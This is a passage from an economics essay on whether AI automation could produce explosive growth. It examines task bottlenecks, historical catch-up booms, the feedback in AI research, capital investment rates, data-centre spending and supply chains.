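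Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". How much they matter depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, output can't exceed that of the scarcest task. If σ is 1 or more, abundance in one task can make up for scarcity in all the others. With σ at 0.5 and two groups of tasks, the production function is

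1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂

This is like a journey in two stages, where the travel times add up. If the stages take equally long and the first becomes instantaneous, the journey takes half as long, so output doubles. It doesn't matter how fast the first stage gets beyond that point. For other values of σ below 1, if tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free,

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

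When half of all tasks, measured by cost, become free, output doubles if σ is 0.5 but rises only 1.35-fold if σ is 0.3. This assumes that the workers and machines that did those tasks become idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and were just as useful there, the output of those tasks would double, and total output would be twice as high in each case.

| Half of all tasks, by cost, become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
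|---|---|---|
| Output if the freed workers and machines stay idle | 1.35 times | 2 times |
| Output if they all move to the other tasks | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| Extra growth if the larger gain takes 10 years | 10% a year | 15% a year |
| Extra growth if it takes 30 years | 3.4% a year | 4.7% a year |

Even the largest gain in the table is temporary. Once the automated tasks are free, they can't get any cheaper, and growth falls back to the rate at which the other tasks improve. But growth can still be very fast for a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu use this as a third argument for explosive growth, since enough automation in a short enough time would raise output by 30 percent a year for a while, whatever happens to growth afterwards.

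Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to cases closer to present-day AI. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so making it free would raise output by 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. If cognitive work accounts for a third of output, making all of it free would raise output by 50 percent if σ is 0.5 and by just under 20 percent if σ is 0.3. In these examples, they exclude any effect on research and assume that the freed workers stay idle. Computers offer some support for the argument, since Jones notes that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on our desktop than people did in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive.

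The value of σ is the weakest part of the calculation. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 for the whole economy. They cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, a related but different quantity. If σ were 0.75, making half of all tasks free would raise output 8-fold, even if the freed workers stayed idle. The results also change quickly as the share of free tasks rises. With 95 percent of tasks free, output rises 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3 and 20-fold if it is 0.5.

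### Why past automation left growth steady

Machines have been taking over human work for two centuries without making growth faster, which is odd if automation can cause explosive growth. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, debated whether AI could do so. They considered AI that could do most or all human work, far beyond GPT-4, which was then among the best systems. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the rate of the past century, or about 20 percent a year per person, for at least a decade. If such AI came into use, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent.

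Clancy uses a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones to explain why growth has been steady. Suppose that an invention requires many tasks, and that each task takes 1 percent more hours every year because ideas are getting harder to find. Every year, machines start doing 1 percent of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the remaining ones. Each remaining task then has 1 percent more workers, just enough to do the extra work. Invention continues at the same pace, and so does economic growth. In this model, growth speeds up only if automation speeds up or becomes complete.

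Jones and Tonetti have since tried to measure how fast automation went. By their estimate, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so the share left to people fell from 67 to 19 percent, or by about 1.7 percent a year. If the division of income between capital and labour stays stable, their model implies that

growth of output per person = people's own improvement + other productivity growth + (rate of automation) / (1 − σ)

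The rate of automation is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With people getting 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, other productivity falling by 0.6 percent a year and σ at 0.3, the three terms add up to about 2.3 percent, close to actual growth. Nearly all of this comes from automation. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth from then to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

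These figures support Clancy's explanation, since automation at a constant rate produces constant growth. If machines took over about 7 percent of people's remaining tasks each year, four times the past rate, those tasks would halve in a decade and growth would be about 10 percent. Growth of 30 percent would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks each year.

But the measurements are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, an approach they call heroic. At the task level, they estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

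In the debate, Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would probably require automation to speed up or become complete, and argued that AI would make this happen. Earlier machines each replaced a small part of production, and engineers had to redesign factories around them. A sufficiently general AI system could take over many tasks at once with less redesign, and its computing power grows with investment, whereas the supply of engineers grows slowly. He estimated that even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated, automating the rest might raise output by a factor of 10 to 100. With σ between 0.3 and 0.5, the formula gives a 7- to 16-fold rise if all the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, so a tenfold rise is plausible but a hundredfold rise would need a higher σ.

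Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation. Much work is physical, crops take time to grow, and diseases take time to progress in a clinical trial. An AI system may have to learn some jobs at the pace of an apprentice because that is how fast the data appear. People may also prefer a human performer or judge. Besiroglu replied that researchers could run many experiments at once and design them better, and that investors would put money into easing whatever bottlenecks were slowing the economy. Clancy answered that the incentive to ease bottlenecks has always existed, and has strengthened as wages rose, without ever speeding up growth.

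The history of automation supports Clancy's position if AI takes over tasks at roughly the same pace as earlier technologies. It is much weaker evidence if AI takes them over several times faster, because no earlier technology did. Besiroglu ended the debate less certain than he began it and recommended a probability between 25 and 75 percent.

### Slow explosions and fast ones

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless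 some tasks always need people.

The faster simulation has growth of 4.2 percent from the outset, about twice the actual rate. The slower one is very uncertain in the long run. Its growth rate eventually approaches

growth per person = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Φ measures the total strength of the feedback between output, ideas and automation. Jones and Tonetti calculate that Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent, this implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year, though the economy would take centuries to reach that rate. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and if it were slightly above 1, growth would explode. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth with Φ at 0.95 would be zero. Simulated growth over the next few decades depends much less on small differences in Φ.

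Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. Forecasts also depend on the assumed date of automation. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), objects that Jones and Tonetti don't consider early enough dates for automation, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

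In several models, the explosion comes sooner. Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, links investment in computing power to automation and then to output, and Jones and Tonetti list it among the models in which explosive growth is possible. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors, so that progress in one can speed up another, and lets higher output fund more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

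The two models have similar ingredients but give very different forecasts, a few years in one case and a few decades in the other. This is probably in part because Davidson and colleagues begin with software research already automated, whereas Jones and Tonetti have machines take over tasks gradually. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, which Clancy doubted.

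### Is the feedback in AI research strong enough yet?

AI systems now do part of the research that improves them, so researchers can begin to measure this feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether it could keep AI progress accelerating without more researchers or computing power. For this to happen, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

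return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

The return to research is the ratio that Bloom estimated at 0.32 for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1 for AI algorithms, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year while research inputs roughly triple. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. From the relation between computing power and this score, they estimate the last of the three numbers at 6.5. The feedback can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent (1 / 6.5).

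The actual effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' work is only one part of research, which also needs computing power for experiments.

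The threshold is uncertain. Estimates of algorithmic progress cited by Cunningham and colleagues range from 2.5-fold a year, for the initial training of the largest models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If progress is tenfold and research inputs still triple each year, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below the reported 9 percent. If progress is 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18 percent. The productivity gain is at least as uncertain. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain over 16 points is 4.4 percent per point, which is below even the threshold of about 7 percent.

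So the feedback probably could not sustain itself over the whole period, but it may be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *Economics of Recursive Self Improvement*, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

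Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise output elsewhere. Progress is easy to check when the goal is a faster program or a better test score, so AI could improve quickly at such tasks but slowly at those where progress is harder to check. The bottleneck argument would then still apply to most of the economy, even if it no longer applied to AI research.

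### Where the starting growth rate matters

The economy's current growth rate does not appear in the condition for accelerating growth, β + λ/φ > 1, and does not affect how much output rises when half of all tasks become free. Both results would be the same for an economy growing at 0.1 percent as for one growing at 3 percent, if the two were otherwise alike.

The level of income matters more for the economy that builds its own AI workers. Its eventual growth rate depends on what an AI worker costs compared with what it produces, and the figure of $150,000 comes from the productivity and capital of today's United States. In a much poorer economy, the same AI worker would have worse techniques to work with, so it would produce less and growth would be slower.

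The time until growth explodes, by contrast, depends heavily on the starting growth rate. For a simplified version of their fast simulation, Jones and Tonetti use the earlier formula for the years until hyperbolic growth reaches infinity, with Φ − 1 in place of B. With their Φ of 2.06 and starting growth of 4.2 percent, the formula gives about 22 years. The full simulation takes nearly 40 years because of the weak links. Starting from 2 percent growth, the formula gives 47 years, and from a Malthusian 0.1 percent it gives more than 900. Starting at a modern growth rate could therefore shorten the wait by centuries, but it would not create the feedback needed for an explosion.

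The growth rate that matters for this formula is that of the process that feeds back on itself, which need not be the whole economy. AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If the feedback within AI research had a total strength of 1.1, just above the threshold, the formula would give about 9 years for algorithms, compared with 333 years for a whole economy growing at 3 percent. This helps explain how Davidson and colleagues can get an explosion within six years even though output grows so slowly. For output growth to accelerate too, AI would still have to take over most of the tasks that people do outside AI research.

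## Has any economy accelerated sharply from a modern starting point?

Several economies have grown at close to 10 percent a year since 1945, some for decades, but all started well behind the richest countries. Economists call this catch-up growth, in which a poorer economy adopts techniques that others already use. A frontier economy already uses the best available techniques, so it has to invent new ones to grow. No frontier economy has sustained growth near 10 percent for long, even while adopting electricity or computers.

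In the table, growth is the annual percentage change in output per head unless the row names another measure, and investment is a percentage of total output.

| | Growth before | Growth during | Duration | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1957–69 | about 2 (1890–1940) | 9 | 12 years | 25 to 35 |
| South Korea and Taiwan, early 1960s to mid-1990s | 1 to 4 | 6 to 7 | over 30 years | under 20 at first, 25 to 37 later |
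| China, 1978–2011 | 2 to 4 | about 9 | over 30 years | 35 to 45 |
| Germany, France and Italy, 1950–73 (output per hour) | 1.5 to 2 | 5 to 6 | 23 years | 20 to 25 |
| United States during electrification, 1890–1930 | 1.5 to 2 | about 2 | 40 years | 15 to 20 |
| United States, 1995–2004 (output per hour) | about 1.5 | about 3 | 9 years | about 20 |
| Guyana, 2020–24 (total output) | 2 to 5 | 40 | 5 years, then 15 to 20 percent in 2025 | no usable figure |

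Except for the growth figures for Japan and Guyana, these are mostly round numbers that show only the rough scale. The Chinese rates are official, and many economists consider them somewhat too high.

### Why late starters grew faster

Parente and Prescott (2004), in *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels*, measured how long 56 countries took to go from 10 to 20 percent of the 1985 American income level, or from about $2,000 to $4,000 a head at 1990 prices. Countries that reached the lower mark before 1950 took a median of 45 years, or 1.6 percent growth a year. Those that reached it after 1950 took 15 years, or 4.7 percent a year. Both groups started from the same income, so a lower starting point does not explain the later group's faster growth. The later countries did have a richer world around them, and they could copy its techniques, buy its machines and sell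 to its consumers.

Countries behind the technological frontier had a lot to copy. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) tracks 25 major technologies of the last 200 years across 139 countries and estimates that countries adopted them 42 years late on average. A frontier economy growing at 2 percent a year becomes 2.3 times richer in that time.

How much catching up adds to growth depends on how much of the gap a country closes, and how quickly:

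growth of the poorer country ≈ growth of the frontier + ln(change in relative income) / years

Between 1957 and 1969, Japan's output per head rose from 25 to 50 percent of the American level, while the American level rose by 40 percent. Japanese output per head therefore grew 2.8-fold, or 9 percent a year. Just under 3 percentage points of this matched American growth, and the other 6 came from catching up.

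Such growth was impossible in 1700, when the richest country was less than three times as rich as the poorest. Closing that whole gap in 30 years would have added less than 4 percentage points a year to the poorest country's growth. Fast catch-up growth is possible only when much richer modern economies already exist, which is one clear way the starting point matters.

An income gap does not close by itself, though. Latin America's income has stayed at about a quarter of the leader's for a century. Parente and Prescott extend Hansen and Prescott's model of farms and factories by adding a number for how efficiently each country uses modern techniques. In this model, a country that starts to industrialise in 1900 doubles its income in 50 years just because techniques are better by then. To double it in 15 years, the country also has to use those techniques more efficiently. They think countries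 do this mainly by removing rules that protect established producers from better methods. China, for example, dismantled much of its central planning after 1978 and kept its provinces from blocking each other's goods.

Parente and Prescott included only countries that had reached the 10 percent mark by 1965 and stayed above it, so the median of 15 years excludes countries that never took off.

### What fast growth costs

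A country that can copy every technique still needs time to build the capital to use them. Parente and Prescott simulated Japan by raising its efficiency to the American level in 1957 and letting the economy invest. With capital's share in production set at 0.40, the simulated economy caught up faster than Japan did, and at 0.70 it caught up more slowly. Shares between 0.55 and 0.65 fitted the actual record.

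These shares are much higher than the usual estimates for buildings and machines. They make sense only if capital also includes skills, research and the know-how inside firms. The model then implies that a country invests 35 to 55 percent of measured output in these other forms of capital, on top of roughly 20 percent in physical capital. National accounts mostly leave this spending out, so the evidence for it is indirect. If Parente and Prescott are right, much of the time in a growth miracle is spent training people and building organisations. AI systems might need less of that time, because developers can copy a trained system.

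The physical investment is easier to calculate. If the ratio of capital to output stays constant, capital has to grow as fast as output after replacing what wears out:

investment share = (capital / output) × (growth + depreciation)

The table assumes that 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

| Growth of total output, percent a year | 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment share if capital is 3 times yearly output | 24% | 45% | 75% | 105% |
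| Investment share if capital is 2 times yearly output | 16% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

The upper row roughly fits the world today, which invests about 25 percent of its output and grows at 3 percent a year, and China late in its boom. Japan in the 1960s was closer to the lower row. With today's kind of capital, growth of 30 percent a year would require investing more than the economy's entire output. This problem doesn't arise in the model where an economy builds its own AI workers, because they are so cheap that, before depreciation, all the economy's capital is worth only about eight months of output.

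### Western Europe closed the gap and then slowed down

Western Europe was already industrial in 1950, so it is closer to a modern starting point than China or Korea. Output per hour in Germany, France and Italy rose from 38 percent of the American level in 1950 to 73 percent in 1973, so it grew about 2.9 percentage points a year faster than American output per hour. If American output per hour grew at about the same rate as American output per head, output per hour in the three European countries grew between 5 and 6 percent a year.

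Some of this was recovery from the war, but probably not most of it. Parente and Prescott give output per hour in the six founding members of what became the European Union, as a percentage of the American level:

| 1870 | 1913 | 1938 | 1957 | 1973 | 1993 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 53 | 57 | 53 | 78 | 102 | 101 |

By 1957, the six countries had regained their 1913 position relative to the United States. They then gained on it by 2.4 percent a year until 1973 and by 1.3 percent a year until 1993. They stopped gaining once they had caught up, as one would expect if their extra growth came from adopting American methods.

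Parente and Prescott credit the common market that the six founded in 1957. They compare the founders with Switzerland, Austria, Finland and Sweden, which stayed outside until at least 1995. Productivity in these four countries fell from 106 percent of the founders' level in 1957 to 81 percent in 1993. But it was still at 96 percent in 1973, and most of the fall came after the four had gained largely free trade in industrial goods with the common market. Sweden and Switzerland had also come through the war undamaged and had less catching up to do. The comparison is weak evidence for the role of trade, though the slowdown near the frontier does not depend on it.

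### Electricity and computers at the frontier

The United States overtook Britain during the age of electricity. British output per head was nearly a third higher than American output per head in 1870 and a third lower in 1929, so the United States grew about 1.2 percentage points a year faster for six decades. This was mostly because Britain grew slowly, while American growth stayed near 2 percent a year.

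In the Marginal Revolution post *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?*, economist Tyler Cowen replies to an AI researcher's forecast that American growth could exceed 20 percent within ten years. Electricity, consumer goods and fast travel transformed daily life in the half-century after 1870, but Cowen knows of no extreme growth figures from those years and calls the ones he has seen "mediocre". He suspects that statistics don't capture a long series of qualitative changes, and he trusts the visible change more than the numbers.

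He may well be right that official growth was too low, because price indices handle improvements in quality badly, such as the change from candles to electric lamps. But even if the statistics missed half of all growth, the true rate would have been about 4 percent a year. If statisticians undercount the benefits of AI in the same way, measured growth will again look modest. Electricity's history is therefore a reason to expect AI to change daily life more than it changes GDP.

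Electricity may have had a larger effect later, since it was probably one of the technologies behind the break in American productivity in the 1930s. But American growth still stayed far below the rates of catch-up growth.

Computers gave a clearer but shorter boost. American output per hour grew about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995, about 3 percent a year over the next nine years, and then about 1.5 percent a year again. The faster years left productivity about 14 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. This was a large gain in income, but a similar boost today would raise American growth only to between 3 and 4 percent for a decade.

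Parente and Prescott found that no country already among the richest had quadrupled its income per head in 25 years, which would take growth of 5.7 percent a year. The leading country had always needed at least 80 years, which means growth of at most 1.7 percent a year.

### Guyana bought its boom from abroad

Growth in Guyana, a South American country of 0.8 million people, accelerated sharply after oil production began at the end of 2019. Output grew by 2.1 percent in 2017, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Guyana* (2018), and by 5.4 percent in 2019, according to FocusEconomics' *Economic Growth in Guyana*. FocusEconomics puts growth at 43.5 percent in 2020 and 20.1 percent in 2021, and the International Monetary Fund's *Guyana* (2025) puts it at 63.3 percent in 2022, 33.8 percent in 2023 and 43.6 percent in 2024. Over those five years, output rose 5.4-fold, an average of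 40 percent a year.

ExxonMobil and its partners had found the oil in 2015, under more than a mile of water. Guyana could not have paid for the wells and production vessels itself. The World Bank's *Guyana* data sheet shows a current-account deficit of 30 percent of output in 2018 and 55 percent in 2019. This deficit is roughly the amount by which a country's payments for foreign goods, services and capital exceed its earnings from abroad, and foreign investors or lenders have to cover it. The 2019 deficit was $2.8 billion, or about 0.003 percent of world output.

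Selling the oil was just as easy. Exports reached 80 percent of output in 2024. Guyana's 225 million barrels were less than 1 percent of world consumption that year, so the country could expand production by more than half without noticeably lowering the price.

Much of the new output was not Guyanese income. In 2024, oil companies sent earnings worth 9 percent of GDP abroad. A further 22 percent left as net investment flows, mainly because the companies were recovering their costs. Total output rose about 3.7-fold between 2021 and 2025, but workers' real incomes have risen by only 65 percent since 2021, according to the IMF's latest review, as reported in Cato (2026), *IMF Report Claims Guyana's Growth Is Reaching Workers, Households*.

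Guyana's non-oil economy may be a better guide to what an ordinary modern economy can do. It grew by 11.5 to 13.1 percent a year in 2022–24 and by about 14 percent in 2025. Oil money paid for much of this. Government investment reached 36 percent of non-oil output in 2024, and construction led the growth. Guyana also had idle workers, and unemployment fell from 12.8 percent in 2020 to 6.2 percent in 2025. But by early 2025 employers were short of skilled labour and raising pay by more than 10 percent a year. According to Cato, the Fund expects non-oil growth to settle near 7 percent.

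No reliable investment rate is available for the whole economy. The Fund puts investment at 14.7 percent of GDP in 2023, but it also reports capital goods imports of nearly 20 percent of GDP that year. The investment figure therefore probably leaves out most offshore spending.

Growth has been slower since 2024, but it is still very fast. The World Bank's *Guyana* outlook of April 2026 estimates 15.4 percent for 2025, while ABC Color's *La economía de Guyana continúa expandiéndose a uno de los ritmos más* (2026) reports a later Fund estimate of over 19 percent. For 2026, the Bank forecasts 23.7 percent and the Fund 22.3 percent. Such rates last only as long as new oil fields keep opening. In 2025, the Fund projected growth of just 1.1 percent for 2030, because it counted only fields already under development, whose output would have stopped rising by then.

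The world as a whole can't repeat Guyana's boom, because it has no one to borrow from or sell to. Its shipyards, chip factories and power companies would have to produce the equipment for a boom while also supplying everyone else. A worldwide surge in one kind of output would also push down its price. Guyana shows how quickly output can grow when other countries remove almost every bottleneck, but AI would have to remove them from within the world economy.

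### Could the whole world grow at 20 to 30 percent?

Read optimistically, the Asian cases suggest that modern conditions can support growth of around 10 percent for decades. China grew this fast with about a fifth of the world's people, so such growth is not limited to small countries. It built power stations, cities and factories and moved hundreds of millions of workers off the land, and the construction and training needed for growth did not hold it far below 10 percent. This is good evidence against the idea that a large modern economy can't expand much faster than 3 percent.

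But the cases fit better with the view that an economy can grow this fast only when it has more advanced economies to copy. Western Europe lost its growth advantage when it reached the American level, and Japan also slowed as it came closer. China could grow at 10 percent a year largely because it could copy what richer economies had already built. Frontier economies have never grown at similar rates, even with good institutions and plenty of capital.

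Catch-up growth alone cannot plausibly bring the world to explosive growth. American output per head is roughly three and a half times the world average. If every country reached the American level within 25 years, while the United States kept growing at 2 percent a year, world output per head would grow by about 7 percent a year. For growth to reach 20 percent, the whole world would have to catch up in less than eight years, and for 30 percent, in about five. Japan took 12 years just to get from a quarter of the American level to half.

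AI could let even the richest countries grow by copying AI workers and the equipment they use. Their growth would then resemble China's more than America's, so the slow past growth of frontier economies would be a poor guide. But the record of catch-up growth is evidence for only about 10 percent a year. Reaching 30 percent would require equipment that pays for itself several times faster than today's, and the world would have to make all of that equipment while it grew.

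## Do existing capital, trade and capable states speed a transition or slow it?

Today's economy would start building that equipment with advantages Britain lacked in 1760: a large stock of capital, specialised suppliers all over the world, and governments that can raise enormous sums. These advantages probably let AI spread faster than steam did. They do much less to make growth of 30 percent a year possible, and governments can use the same powers to hold AI back.

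### How fast can an economy add to its capital?

The earlier formula for the investment share can be turned round to show how fast capital grows:

growth of capital = (investment / output) / (capital / output) − depreciation

The world invests 25 percent of its output. With capital worth three years of output and 5 percent of it wearing out each year, capital grows by 3.3 percent a year. Investing half of all output would raise this only to 11.7 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year would require investing 105 percent of output, as calculated earlier, which is impossible.

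If the economy invested 25 percent of its output and grew steadily at 30 percent a year, its capital could therefore be worth only 0.71 years of output (0.25 / 0.35), or eight and a half months. Each dollar of capital would have to produce about four times as much as it does now. If the economy invested 40 percent, its capital could be worth 14 months.

An economy with a lot of capital can at first grow faster than its capital stock by getting more out of what it already owns. Suppose output grew by 30 percent a year for five years and investment stayed at 25 percent of output. Output would then be 3.7 times as large and capital about 1.5 times as large, so each unit of capital would produce 2.5 times as much. AI could help by running machines and offices that now stand idle at night. If capital's share in production is 0.4 and technology doesn't change, the effective workforce would have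 to grow almost sevenfold to produce that much. For the United States, that means nearly a billion AI workers alongside 165 million people.

At the earlier guess of $15,000 per AI worker, a billion AI workers would cost about $15 trillion, roughly half of one year's American output. This is affordable if spread over five years, but not enough chips exist yet. *Explosive growth from AI automation* estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The $15 trillion also excludes the robots that physical work would need.

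Britain had much less capital to put to better use. In the 1760s it invested perhaps 5 percent of its output, which is within the range of historians' estimates. If its capital was worth two years of output and wore out by 2 percent a year, that investment would have increased it by only 0.5 percent a year. This held industry back less than it might have, because early spinning machines were cheap and many mill owners could pay for them from family savings and profits. Railways cost far more, but at the height of the railway boom in 1847 Britain spent roughly 7 percent of its output on them, so even a nineteenth-century economy could move a lot of money into a new technology once investors believed in it.

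### When old equipment gets in the way

Existing capital can also delay a transition, because its owners have already paid for it. A firm gains from replacing a working machine only if

running cost of the old machine > running cost of the new machine + yearly capital cost of the new machine

Suppose an old machine costs $60 a day to run, a new one costs $40 a day to run, and either costs $30 a day to buy and finance. A firm with neither machine would choose the new one, because it costs $70 a day in total and the old one costs $90. But a firm that already owns the old machine would keep it, because running it costs only $60 a day. This is one reason British mill owners with good water wheels were slow to buy steam engines.

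At today's rates of investment and wear, 43 percent of the world's capital in ten years will be things that already exist. Many of them, such as houses, roads and power lines, will be as useful with AI as without it. But a factory laid out for human workers may need rebuilding before AI can run it, and its owner may prefer to wait until the old equipment wears out.

AI software largely avoids this problem because people can use it on computers and phones they already have. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* describes AI as building on electricity, connectivity and computing, and finds that people adopt it fastest where all three are in place. Nearly four billion people lack these basics. Steam engines had no such foundation, and the railways that later carried their coal were made possible by steam. Existing capital therefore helps AI most in office work and least where AI needs new machines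 or buildings.

### Can spending on data centres keep growing?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That equals about 2.3 percent of American output, or 0.6 percent of world output. Before industry, Britain probably put only 2 to 4 percent of its output into fixed investment of every kind. The comparison is loose, since the four companies also build outside the United States and Amazon's total includes warehouses. The sum is still only about 0.2 percent of the world's capital.

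The four companies' investment passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Few companies in history could have raised investment so quickly, and these could because they already had very profitable businesses. But investment now uses nearly all the cash those businesses bring in. In the first nine months of 2026, the companies invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In the same period a year earlier, they invested $257.4 billion out of $401.7 billion.

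Three of the four now spend more than they earn. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which is the cash left from their operations after investment, was minus $45.2 billion for the quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year before. To keep expanding, the companies have to borrow or sell shares, and here too a modern economy has an advantage. The same four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), which also reports a Bank of America estimate that investment by the big data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

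Growth of 84 percent a year can't last long, however rich the lenders are. After about six years at that rate, the four companies would be investing as much as the whole world does today. Well before then, they would have to take workers, materials and savings from housing, transport and other industries, and show investors that AI earned more than those industries did.

Physical supply may become a limit sooner than money. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft has cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries". The cut is a small part of its $170 billion plan, but the company had the money and could not get the capacity in time. Spending figures can also hide shortages, because if factories can't make more chips or memory, some of the extra spending only raises their price.

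### Equipment that lasts and equipment that needs replacing

The benefit of this investment also depends on how long the equipment lasts. A company that spends $100 billion a year on machines that last three years will never own more than $300 billion worth of them at the price it paid. If they last 20 years, it can build up $2 trillion worth. British canals, mills and railway lines stayed useful for generations, even when their first owners went bankrupt.

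Data centres combine both kinds of equipment. The buildings and power connections can last for decades, but the chips become outdated quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a chip works for three years when they estimate the price of computation, while the companies typically spread its cost over five or six years in their accounts. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that investing 20 percent of output is enough for explosive growth, but they assume that wear is negligible. If 30 percent of the equipment wears out every year, the economy has to invest 40 percent of output. China has invested that much, but the world as a whole never has.

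Short-lived equipment makes it harder to accumulate a large stock, but it also reduces the delay caused by old machines, because new ones soon replace them. The price of a given amount of computation has halved about every two and a half years. At that rate, a company that replaces its chips after three years gets 2.3 times as much computing power for the same money.

### Cotton then and chips now

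Trade eased Britain's land shortage as its population grew. Wool needs pasture, but Britain could buy cotton grown on American land, most of it by enslaved people. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz calculated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken over 23 million acres of pasture, more than all the farmland Britain had. Britain also imported grain and meat from Ireland. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had taxed foreign grain, and much more food then came from continental Europe and America. Britain paid for these imports with manufactured goods.

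The modern counterpart is a supply chain that no single country could easily reproduce. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and three companies in South Korea and the United States supply nearly all the fast memory the chips need. This specialisation speeds up AI because every data-centre company can buy from the best producers, who spread their huge development costs over the world market. Without trade, each large economy would first have to spend years building its own chip industry.

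Dependence on a few suppliers also makes the supply chain fragile. In 1860, the United States supplied about four fifths of Britain's raw cotton. When the American Civil War cut off most of it, mills in Lancashire closed and hundreds of thousands of people had to live on relief. Other growers, mainly in India and Egypt, could increase their harvests within a few years. A new chip factory also takes years to build, but it needs skilled engineers and specialized machines that are scarce too. A war or blockade around Taiwan could therefore delay AI for longer than the cotton famine delayed British textiles.

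Electricity is harder to trade than chips. A data centre needs it delivered to its site, so even a company that can import every chip it needs may have to wait for a power station or a grid connection.

The world as a whole can't import land or energy, but it is far from running out of either. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that the planet receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. They conclude that land and energy leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold even without any gain in efficiency. At 30 percent growth a year, a hundredfold increase would take less than 18 years. They count forests and farmland as available for building, and their calculation doesn't show how quickly anyone could build the solar farms and power lines.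 They judge it unlikely, with a probability of 10 to 33 percent, that shortages of land, energy or capital would prevent explosive growth.

### How quickly do technologies reach other countries?

Trade also spreads the new technology. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies invented over the past two centuries. They inferred the dates from the shape of each country's adoption curve, which rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so a curve that is still steep suggests a recent start. For steam and motor ships, the estimated dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

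On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, or 45 years in the published version, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). This delay shortened by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so modern globalisation and digital technology can't fully explain it. The estimates are uncertain for individual countries, because the method gave plausible and precise dates in only two thirds of cases.

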